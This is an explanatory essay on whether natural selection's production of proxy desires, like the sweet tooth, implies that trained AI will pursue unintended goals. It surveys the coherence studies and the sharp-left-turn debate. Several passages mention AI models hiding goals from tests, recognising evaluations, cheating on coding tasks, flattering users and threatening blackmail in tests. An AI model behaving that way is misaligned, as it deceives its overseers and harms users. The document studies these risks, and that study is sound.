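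Self-deception and boasting are mostly cases of value discordance, because they may help a person win mates or status while making their beliefs less accurate. A machine doesn't compete for mates, but people may still reward it for being persuasive. If the people who score its answers prefer confident ones, training can teach it to exaggerate its confidence. It has also learned from much writing by overconfident people. These biases could therefore carry over to machines more easily than biases that come from hunger or small brains.

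### How coherent AI models are

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google, suspected that more intelligent things are less coherent, an idea he named the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He asked scientists he knew to help test it. They listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five raters ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behaviour. Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, the more intelligent ones tended to rank lower for coherence.

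The survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its reasons. An agent could also become less coherent and still get more done. If coherence is the share of its capability that an agent directs towards its goal, an agent with a capability of 10 and 80 per cent coherence has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 and 30 per cent coherence has an effective capability of 30. For this reason, Jakub argues in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that we should ask how much influence a system has on the world.

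Later work measured the models' behaviour directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether one utility function can account for a model's choices across many scenarios. More capable models had more coherent preferences. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. A consistent ranking of many options is therefore unlikely to be an accident. But these are stated preferences, and a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked, perhaps because it learned common human opinions, without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

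Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

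They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate.

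Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with smaller models, their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably.

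Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure offers limited support for this because it is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, while a new one has 0.1 and 0.9. Error-incoherence rises from 50 to 90 per cent, yet the new model's answers scatter much less. An online post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, makes a similar point and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. It also objects that the paper largely assumes away scheming models, which might answer test questions well while hiding their goals.

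The tests also used tasks with clear targets, where Hägele and colleagues think training rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. So we can learn from the experiments how models fail at tasks they were meant to do well, but much less about what models would do with a goal their developers did not intend.

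The results of Mazeika's and Hägele's teams are compatible, because a system can have consistent goals and still make inconsistent errors, just as a chess player who wants to win every game can blunder in a different way each time. Averaging also easily removes some of this variation. With ten independent answers, it divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias unchanged, and Hägele's team confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls in this way. This is harder for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a customer's files can't be repeated and averaged.

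Developers have a strong reason to reduce scatter in agents too. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of ruining its work at each step, it will finish a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent raises this to 90 per cent. The models that Hägele's team tested came out in the first half of 2025, and newer ones can finish much longer tasks, so they must make fewer serious mistakes per step or correct more of them. An agent can be this reliable without a single lifelong goal, just as a good taxi driver can reliably reach a new address with each passenger.

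## Why organisms pursue proxies instead of fitness

Even a perfectly coherent agent can want anything. Evolved animals don't seem to want fitness above all and treat everything else as a means to it, even though natural selection has favored fitness for as long as there has been life. Someone who puts salt on an egg, for example, is not thinking about descendants.

### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, attribute the expectation that organisms pursue fitness to our habit of explaining things by their purposes. Selection keeps the variants that leave more copies, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, so it is easy to assume that animals have the same goal. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue instead that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers."

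An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped an animal's ancestors reproduce. It operates whenever its usual trigger appears, whether or not it still helps. When Susan salts her eggs, a biologist who sees people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that liking matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the period up to about 12,000 years ago when our ancestors foraged. Their answer could be the same even if salt is now bad for Susan. Salt is a proxy, which means something an agent wants that correlated with the selection criterion in the conditions that shaped the agent.

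Incest avoidance is a more elaborate case. Close relatives often carry the same harmful recessive mutations, so an animal that wanted fitness would have to work out who its siblings were and avoid mating with them. Humans seem to rely on a cue instead. People tend to feel no sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with during the first several years of life, and among foragers those were mostly brothers and sisters. Israeli kibbutzim (collective farms) raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, and the children grew up with little sexual interest in one another, although they would have been suitable mates. The mechanism was responding to its usual cue in a place where the cue no longer indicated kinship. Tooby and Cosmides remark that anyone determined to find a benefit in this lack of interest could always invent one.

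### Too few children to learn from

The evolutionary optimality challenge applies here too, because we need to explain why humans did not evolve to want only fitness. A creature that did, and worked out everything else from there, would drop any habit that stopped increasing its fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes such creatures. They would eat because they had concluded that food was necessary for reproduction, and they would refuse sweets once sweets became harmful. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were so ill that they burdened the family more than they helped it.

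The economist Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that nobody has enough children to learn which choices lead to having more. An animal that judged foods by how many offspring they led to would get only a few results in its lifetime.

In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. An animal tries each option once and then commits to whichever produced more offspring, choosing at random if they tie. A wins with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A only two thirds of the time and averages 14/9 offspring after the trial. An animal born with a taste for A always chooses it and averages 15/9. This 7 per cent advantage would double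 the ratio of animals with the taste to animals without it in about ten generations, and multiply it about a thousandfold in a hundred.

An animal's tastes exist because its ancestors tried far more options than it could try for itself. But genes hold no record of which tree has ripe fruit this week, so an animal that inherited fixed movements instead of tastes would go hungry. Economists compare this to a firm whose owner cannot watch the daily work and therefore pays the manager for results. The comparison describes a division of work in which genes influence what the animal likes and the animal finds out how to get it.

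Robson also compares likings to the scores in Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The program could not calculate to the end of the game, so it searched some moves ahead and then added up points for the remaining pieces and the quality of the position. A statistical analysis of many complete games could set these points according to how much each piece contributes to winning. A program that gives points for capturing a queen will beat one that scores only checkmate and can't search that far ahead, even though capturing queens is not the aim of chess.

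Giving each option a value also takes less information than listing the correct choice for every pair. For 100 foods, this means specifying 100 values instead of 4,950 choices. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson shows that in repeated gambles with unknown odds, individuals do as well as possible if they follow a simple rule and value each outcome by the expected number of offspring it produces. Any other rule that always does as well must choose as if it used the same values.

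### When wanting fitness would have been best

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out when a creature would do best by caring only about descendants. In their model, an animal can take some food or leave it. Taking it changes the animal's chance of surviving to reproduce by a true amount Δ, which may be negative if a jealous rival is guarding the food. The animal has only an estimate of this amount, δ. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and eating is worth an extra y for its own sake, so it eats if y + δ is greater than 0. The best value of y satisfies

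average of Δ, given that δ = −y, is 0

The animal should therefore hesitate exactly where eating makes no difference on average. If its estimates are right at that point, y is 0 and the animal does best by wanting only success, but if they are wrong, it does better if it also likes food.

Suppose that when an animal believes a meal will change its chance of success by δ, the true change averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. Then the best strength for its liking of food, y, is 0.2, on a scale where success itself is worth 1. If the animal believes a meal will lower its chance of success by 10 percentage points, the meal will on average raise that chance by 5 points (0.1 − 0.05). The animal would eat the meal if it had the liking and refuse it otherwise. If its estimates were less informative and the true change averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1, and the animal would eat almost regardless of what it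 believed. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking and coughing, which we can hardly suppress however good our reasons seem.

If people had better beliefs about nutrition, they wouldn't need a taste for healthy food, but such beliefs are much harder to evolve than tastes. A small mutation can make someone like carrots a little more, and it will spread if carrots are good for people, however complicated the reason. Many mutations would have to fit together for a brain to start out knowing about vitamin A, what it does for the body and how that affects reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a couple of dozen pages could describe basic grammar, which we seem to be born ready to learn. A summary of nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

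The model also explains some temptation. A forager may be able to judge the dangers of a hunt fairly reliably, but not whether it is safe to skip a meal, because a famine can follow years of plenty. It can therefore be useful for food within reach to be more tempting than food that must be hunted. Cashews on the table are harder to resist than cashews in the cupboard, and on this account the same would have been true in the Pleistocene.

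### A sweet tooth and a reasoner

A hypothetical choice between two foods shows both the advantages and the risk of a proxy. Sweet food gives 1.0 units of fitness and plain food gives 0.6. One agent reasons about fitness and picks the better food 70 per cent of the time. The other just likes sweetness and picks the sweet food 95 per cent of the time. Later, sweet food becomes less nourishing and gives only 0.4 units.

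| Agent | Average fitness when sweet food gives 1.0 | Average fitness when sweet food gives 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about fitness | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 |
| Likes sweetness | 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98 | 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.41 |

The sweet tooth does better than the reasoner by 0.10 in the old conditions and worse by 0.13 in the new ones. If conditions alternated, the reasoner would do better overall only if the bad kind of sweet food made up more than about 43 per cent of meals (0.10 ÷ 0.23). Our ancestors had fruit and honey but no sweet shops, so the sweet tooth would have won easily.

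A reasoner that was right more than 95 per cent of the time would beat the sweet tooth in both conditions, as long as the reasoning took no extra food or time. People who have read about nutrition may be close to that accuracy, but they still have the sweet tooth, because learning doesn't remove a preference that spread over thousands of generations.

### Wanting children and other things too

Animals need not choose between wanting descendants and wanting food. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, prove that, under certain conditions, an animal makes the best possible choices if its utility has the form

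utility = offspring + a bonus that depends on the action

The bonus makes up for individuals' ignorance of facts that stayed the same throughout evolution, such as the value of fatty food. For example, people with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other, and they can act on the smell without having heard of immunity. As a side effect, a creature with this bonus will sometimes knowingly accept fewer expected offspring in exchange for more food. This seems to describe people fairly well, since most want children but also want other things.

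The amount of pleasure people get from the same thing also keeps changing. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) explains this by two limits on the brain. Pleasure has a maximum and a minimum, and people can't feel very small differences in it. For example, one tree might yield 10 fruits on average and another 11, each with a standard deviation of 2. If pleasure rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for a hundred, the trees would differ by only 0.01 in expected pleasure, perhaps too little to notice. If pleasure were instead 1 for 10.5 fruits or more and 0 for fewer, the expected values would be about 0.40 and 0.60.

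Rayo and Becker prove that a step of this kind is the best possible design in their model, as long as the step moves as a person's opportunities change. People therefore get used to what they have and compare themselves with their neighbours. They want to do better than expected, which is even further from wanting fitness than a simple love of fruit is.

### What genes can specify

The explanation so far is that organisms pursue proxies because these gave better results than fitness would have as a goal. Another possible reason is evolutionary incapacity, meaning that genes may have had no way to install fitness as a goal. The tongue has receptors for sugar, and genes can connect these to the brain's reward system before a baby has learned anything. No organ detects fitness. People have to learn the concept, and the brain cells involved probably differ from one person to the next, so genes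 can't easily attach a reward to them.

For most of human history, nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness. William Hamilton set out the theory in 1964. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that people don't want fitness for its own sake because selection could not favour brains that rewarded thoughts about fitness while no brain had such thoughts.

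People can adopt the goal of having as many offspring as possible, and a few seem to have done so. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children. Tooby and Cosmides therefore go too far when they suspect that no computational system could have such a goal. Genes can also, to some extent, make behavior depend on fairly abstract facts such as kinship, through cues like having grown up together. But every such cue is another proxy, and it can fail in its own way.

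### Are humans still aligned with evolution?

Humans still pursue the proxies that suited foragers, but many now live in cities where they can buy contraceptives. According to the World Health Organization, 874 million women were using modern contraceptives in 2021. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that world fertility was 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to remain stable, and South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay sperm banks to accept them as donors, but many banks have to pay donors instead.

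Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, concludes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people regularly trade fitness off against other values. Jacob Cannell replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that, judged by results, humans are a spectacular success for evolution. They disagree partly because Soares is considering what people value, while Cannell is considering how well the species has done. Much of the interest in this question comes from what it might imply about the goals of trained AI.

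Cannell measures evolutionary success by population. There are more than eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and Cannell puts the human score at over ten thousand times that of a typical great ape species. Cannell argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, we should find ruins left by intelligent species that stopped breeding, such as cities built by dinosaurs, and we find none. But as far as we know, no other species ever became intelligent enough to fail in this way. Humans are the only case we have, and they developed reliable contraception very late in their history.

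The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller notes that genes have been building brains for about 540 million years, and that living animals still mostly do what spreads their genes, even though brains can sense and learn far more than genes can. But he stresses that enormous numbers of animals whose brains pursued the wrong things died out, and that today's animals descend from the survivors. Their good record is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of brain, or an old kind in new surroundings, will pursue the right things at the first attempt.

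Population size is also a flawed measure of evolutionary success, as a commenter on Cannell's post explains, because selection increases a gene's share of the population, not the population's size. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene makes life harder for everybody as it spreads. Non-carriers have 1.10 surviving offspring each while the gene is rare and 0.90 once it is common. The carriers' advantage spreads the gene to everyone, and the population goes from growing by 10 per cent a generation to shrinking by 5.5 per cent (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945).

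Cannell answers that populations with such genes tend to be replaced by others, which is also a kind of selection. That does happen, but the commenter thinks selection within a species is far stronger, which is the usual view in biology. The shares of a gene's variants always add up to 100 per cent, so the human species as a whole can neither succeed nor fail by this measure. The growth in our numbers is evidence that farming and medicine keep people alive, not that people do what would spread their own genes.

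Most people's fitness is far below the possible maximum. A father passes on half of his genes to each child, so two children carry the equivalent of one full copy, while 550 children conceived through sperm donation carry the equivalent of 275. Few men could match that, since sperm banks need a limited number of donors, but most men never try. Having fewer children can raise fitness if it helps more of them survive, but it usually doesn't in rich countries, where nearly all children survive anyway.

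As Bostrom and colleagues point out, selection could eventually correct this by favouring people who want many children. But the correction would be slow. If 1 per cent of people inherited such a desire and it gave them 10 per cent more children than everyone else, they would make up half the population after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years. Customs, technology and laws change much faster, so selection might always be adapting people to conditions that no longer exist.

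The remaining test is what people consciously try to do. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue that followed Cannell's post, sets out the argument that humans evolved under pressure to maximise their fitness but don't try to. Cannell finds some exceptions in history, such as the biblical instruction to "be fruitful and multiply" and the nobility's concern with bloodlines. But a duke who wants a son to inherit his title is thinking about the family name. He may well have one legitimate heir and ignore a dozen illegitimate children, which he wouldn't do if he were concerned with his genes.

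In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, Kaj Sotala argues that no one should have expected organisms to pursue fitness, because fitness was never a target. At any given time, selection favours particular traits, perhaps darker shells in one century and thicker ones in the next, and biologists use fitness to measure how strongly it favours them. *Concepts of fitness and selection* makes much the same point about four definitions of fitness, and adds that this is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. On Sotala's view, selection favoured traits such as wanting food, sex and children, and people still want these things.

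One reader who replied to Sotala accepted most of the biology and agreed that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy, but still thought evolution a reasonable analogy for training that produces unintended goals. The two positions are closer than they sound. If Sotala is right, an evolved creature's wants will resemble whatever selection happened to favour in its ancestors, as Tooby and Cosmides also say. Even so, the desire for sex spread because sex led to children, and a couple using contraception can satisfy that desire without having any. Someone might have predicted the contraceptive pill from knowing what people enjoy and that they would one day understand chemistry, but not from knowing only that selection had rewarded fitness.

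## The inference from evolution to the goals of trained AI

Natural selection rewarded fitness and produced creatures that want sweets, sex and friends. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect training to go wrong in a similar way. Their argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured one thing, fitness.
2. It produced minds that want other things.
3. Training an AI model resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
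4. So a trained AI will want things its developers did not choose.
5. The gap will widen as the AI gains new options, as it did for humans once they could make ice cream and contraceptives.

Steps 1 and 2 are accurate enough for this purpose, even if Sotala is right that fitness is a measure and not a target. Most of the dispute is about step 3 and how much follows from it.

### How the argument developed

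Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument a technical form in 2019. They pointed out that a search process can produce a system that pursues its own goals, and that these goals may differ from what the search rewarded. One of their examples was evolution producing humans.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky added a reason to expect step 5. He argued that a false belief leads to wrong predictions, and seeing them fail corrects the belief whatever the believer wants, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training examples and differs from the intended one elsewhere. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes this argument at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate.

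Soares named the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn". He imagines an AI whose abilities suddenly extend to physics, bioengineering and psychology, although nobody trained it for its most impressive feats. Its good behaviour then turns out to have been shallow. Apes ate because they were hungry, and they couldn't reason about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to, they still didn't eat for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms to avoid reproducing.

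The fullest recent version is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book uses the analogy with evolution to support its claims about what such an AI would want. As the economist Robin Hanson summarises the reasoning in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy, or that peacocks would like giant tails, and it will be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI trained to be obedient might one day invent "its own sucralose version of subservience", something that satisfies its drives but is of no use to us.

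They can also make the point without evolution. A page on the book's website describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the trainer can't tell from the result which one the AI has learned to like.

### From "can" to "will"

Evolution supports the weak conclusion that a process which rewards one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Humans are an example, and one example is enough to establish this. The online post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weak conclusion but denies that evolution supports anything much stronger.

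Yudkowsky and Soares draw a far stronger conclusion, that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. A single example cannot establish that. If one restaurant gives you food poisoning, you learn that restaurants can cause it, but not how often they do.

SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks the missing support comes from a counting argument. Creationists sometimes argue that proteins could not have evolved, because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful. Similarly, if only a tiny fraction of possible minds would treat us well, a friendly AI seems extremely unlikely. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, Doomimir supposes that a good future requires 100 bits of information about goals to be exactly right. A random choice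 would then succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries.

But neither evolution nor training chooses at random. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Developers likewise start with human writing and earlier models. Gyges concludes that careless people could end up with a disastrous AI, but that the size of the space of possible minds is no reason to think this is inevitable.

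This is a good objection to the counting, and it also applies to the barn. Listing four motives that would get it painted doesn't make each one 25 per cent likely. The pessimists need to show that training favours the wrong ones. Yudkowsky tries to do this with his point about feedback, but it shows only that nothing outside training corrects a wrong goal, not how often training produces one.

Hanson objects that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to our own descendants. Culture and selection will change them, we can't predict what they will want, and they will be more powerful than anyone who has stayed the same. By the book's reasoning, we should expect them to kill everyone else. Some have answered that AI will change faster or that its desires are easier to reshape. Hanson replies that culture also changes quickly and makes humans quite pliable.

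Unlike an AI, human children inherit brains and drives much like their parents'. But parents can predict a good deal about what their children will care about, which counts against the claim that nobody can predict anything about a mind from how it developed.

Some of the standard surprises may have been foreseeable. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's essay, argues that any creature with limited brainpower needs quick ways of detecting things like nourishing food. These detectors check only a few features, so anything else with those features will fool them. On this view, somebody who understood tongues and chemistry could have predicted sucralose, and developers could look for similar weaknesses in an AI. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that nobody would have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries. A developer using Lieder's method can expect some failures of this type, but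 may miss the most important ones.

### Genomes and finished brains

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for their company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject step 3 because natural selection shapes only the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts the finished network. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a second program. The second program might well behave oddly, but we would learn little from that about training a program directly.

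*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further and argues that no genome could reliably make an adult want something as abstract as fitness, however that adult was raised, so evolution failed at a task that was probably impossible. Developers would face the same problem if they could choose only a network's general design and a few settings, then had to let it learn from whatever it came across, but nobody builds AI that way.

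Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that reinforcement learning still rewards behaviour, not beliefs or motives. He lists habits that an AI might come to value for their own sake, as humans came to enjoy sex, such as being polite, solving mathematical problems, ending an answer with a question and telling people what they want to hear. Each can accompany good behaviour in training but would be a bad ultimate aim. Being able to adjust billions of weights doesn't help a developer choose between two motives that earn the same score.

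The genome objection rules out one cause of unwanted goals but not the other. It also weakens the analogy in a way that Harms's reply does not address. Selection could not attach a desire to a concept that no forager had, but a language model has learned a great deal about what people want before anyone trains it with rewards. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, proxies were useful because animals had poor information about what would help them reproduce. An AI that understands its developers' wishes well needs a proxy for them less, although it could still acquire one.

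### Learning within a lifetime

The learning a brain does within a lifetime may be a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that people who want to give an AI good values should study how humans acquire theirs. Byrnes also prefers this comparison to the evolutionary one that Hubinger and colleagues used. When training is compared to lifetime learning, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, and evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search for a few good settings.

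Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, uses the comparison to argue against step 5. Every generation of humans learns afresh, so foragers and city-dwellers are more like two networks trained separately on different data than like the usual picture of one network that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. It is hardly surprising, then, that they want different things. To find out whether goals survive a change of surroundings, we should look at people who move as adults.

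Barnett and colleagues think learning within a lifetime is fairly predictable. If everyone around a child believes that lending money at interest is wrong, the child will almost certainly grow up to believe it too. S.K., who annotated their essay online, replies that this fails for sex outside marriage, which plenty of societies have condemned without stopping. Both examples seem right. An upbringing can reliably teach people to disapprove of something, but is less reliable at stopping them from doing it when they have a strong drive to.

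Byrnes accepts the closer comparison and still finds it worrying. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high fitness. She gave them brains that learn and drives such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested the design in Africa, where it worked well, and then left. When she comes back in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She also gave them a love of novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and now it leads them to explore video games. All the drives still work, but she would not have predicted the results.

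Animals had surprised Ev before, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived. Humans transformed their surroundings themselves, and much faster. Byrnes expects an AI that can invent technology to do the same, and to find ways of satisfying its drives that its designers never considered.

One reader objected that evolution gave humans only a few crude drives, whereas developers give language models a far more detailed description of what we want by training them on court judgments, philosophy books and millions of stories about how people felt. Byrnes doesn't dispute that this description is more detailed, but he doubts that good motives will last once an AI repeatedly changes its ideas and options. Evidence from models that have not yet done this cannot settle whether those motives will last.

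### Testing, correction and the choice of data

Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, which no company plans to do. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed the book, argues that developers can train a model for situations they expect it to face later, whereas natural selection could not prepare humans for birth control.

Selective breeding is a useful intermediate case between evolution and AI training, because breeders have intentions but work with the same biology as evolution. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia points out that people have successfully bred loyal dogs and meaty cattle. Doomimir replies that when breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. He adds that when researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of having fewer young.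 Simplicia thinks a breeder who had considered exactly what they were rewarding could have foreseen these results.

She also thinks developers have much more control than breeders. A forager's life gives selection very little information, roughly how many descendants they left but not how. In pretraining, by contrast, a language model has to predict trillions of tokens, and every prediction has a right answer. With so much correction, fewer strange goals would happen to fit the training data.

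That is true of pretraining, but a model learning to complete a long task by reinforcement learning may get a single score after hours of work, which puts it closer to the forager's position. Simplicia answers that developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for answers that the pretrained model would almost never have given. The penalty keeps the model close to what it learned from human writing. This answer becomes less reassuring as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's ability.

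Harms agrees that AI training differs importantly from evolution in having an intelligent designer who can check, anticipate and adapt, but he doubts that designers will anticipate enough. For example, someone might copy their mind onto a computer and then edit the copy so that it only wants to do accounting. Almost nothing in a model's training deals with whether an AI should respect that copy's wishes, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives dealt with condoms. People who score a model's answers can also reward only what they approve of, and Harms points out that slaveholders would have trained a model to defend slavery.

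Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic reply. They argue that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to defeat them, but its goals must still be good once it is strong enough to do so, so developers will get only one try. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between these two stages. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position, while developers can still notice problems and fix them. They say this is how models became so much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

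If each model is only slightly more powerful than the last, we can learn a lot about it from tests on the one before. We learn less if a model recognises the tests, as S.K. thinks current models probably do, or if its abilities improve very suddenly.

### Whether there will be a sharp left turn

Pope thinks humans made a sudden leap for a reason that does not apply to AI. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. He supposes that a brain updates twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one small change to the genome in that time. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge around 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

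AI developers have no such neglected resource, because they already use most of their computing power for training the network itself. To repeat the human case, they would have to give some inner learning process about a billion times as much computation as the outer one and then leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, whose explosions other car makers don't need to study.

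Quintin Pope concludes that there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this "quite a leap". The same standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison whose causes we understand. Mowshowitz is right that a case can still be evidence after it has been explained. But once we know why a bridge collapsed, we worry mainly about bridges with the same fault. Anyone who uses the human case as evidence about AI therefore has to name a cause that the two share.

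Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics, because they produce ideas, discard the bad ones and build on what remains. By repeating this process, humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, partly because they lost most of what they worked out in a session when it ended.

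He also noted then that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. AI has since done so, which makes his third ingredient, building on earlier results, seem closer. But he expected the least difficulty in mathematics, because software such as Lean can check whether a model's proof is correct. No program can do the same for moral philosophy or military strategy. Pope answers, in a discussion under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that a model can teach itself in any field where it is better at recognising good work than at producing it.

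Pope accepts that progress could be rapid if AI systems take over AI research or collect their own training data, but he does not expect developers to lose control when that happens. He lists eight methods for making models behave well and eleven recent technical advances, and expects no serious conflict between method and advance in any of the 88 pairings. However, humans made those advances, and Soares is worried about what goals an AI will have after it has made its own discoveries.

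The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that good behaviour should carry over to new situations better than abilities do, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. His reason is that judging a result is usually easier than bringing it about. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that has learned human preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI is robustly motivated to act on those preferences. A con artist, for example, may understand very well what his victims want without being motivated to give it to them.

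That reply is correct, but it also weakens the evolution argument. Our ancestors had neither the concept of fitness nor a desire for it, whereas an advanced AI will at least have the concept of what its developers want. Its motives also may not have to be perfect. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes the worry about alien motives seriously, but argues that they are most dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term aims as hard as it can, and that developers don't need to build such an AI.

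### Evidence from the models themselves

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the inference from evolution to estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million. That might be a sensible starting point before a war begins, but once there are reports from the battlefield, even poor ones matter far more. The post concludes that the analogy with evolution may have been useful in 2005, but we should now study how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations.

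Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly do this, and that no observation seems to count against their theory. If a model is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers trained it to appear that way. One could similarly explain a colleague's bringing homemade cookies to the office as part of a plan to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

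The book's online material offers six pieces of evidence, including cases of models cheating on programming tasks, flattering users and threatening blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is recognisably human and so is poor evidence of alien drives. S.K. mentions a stranger case, GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, and adds that human drives are not much comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

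The comparison with the cookies is weaker than it looks, because we know much less about why a model is polite than about why people bake for their colleagues. Friendly behaviour is some evidence of friendly motives, but a model with other motives might behave the same way during training. A better test is to train a model on something known and see what it does elsewhere, or to look inside it. *The Standard Analogy* mentions a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the kind used for telling the time on a clock. They examined the network and found that training had produced what it was meant to produce, a real method for adding such numbers.

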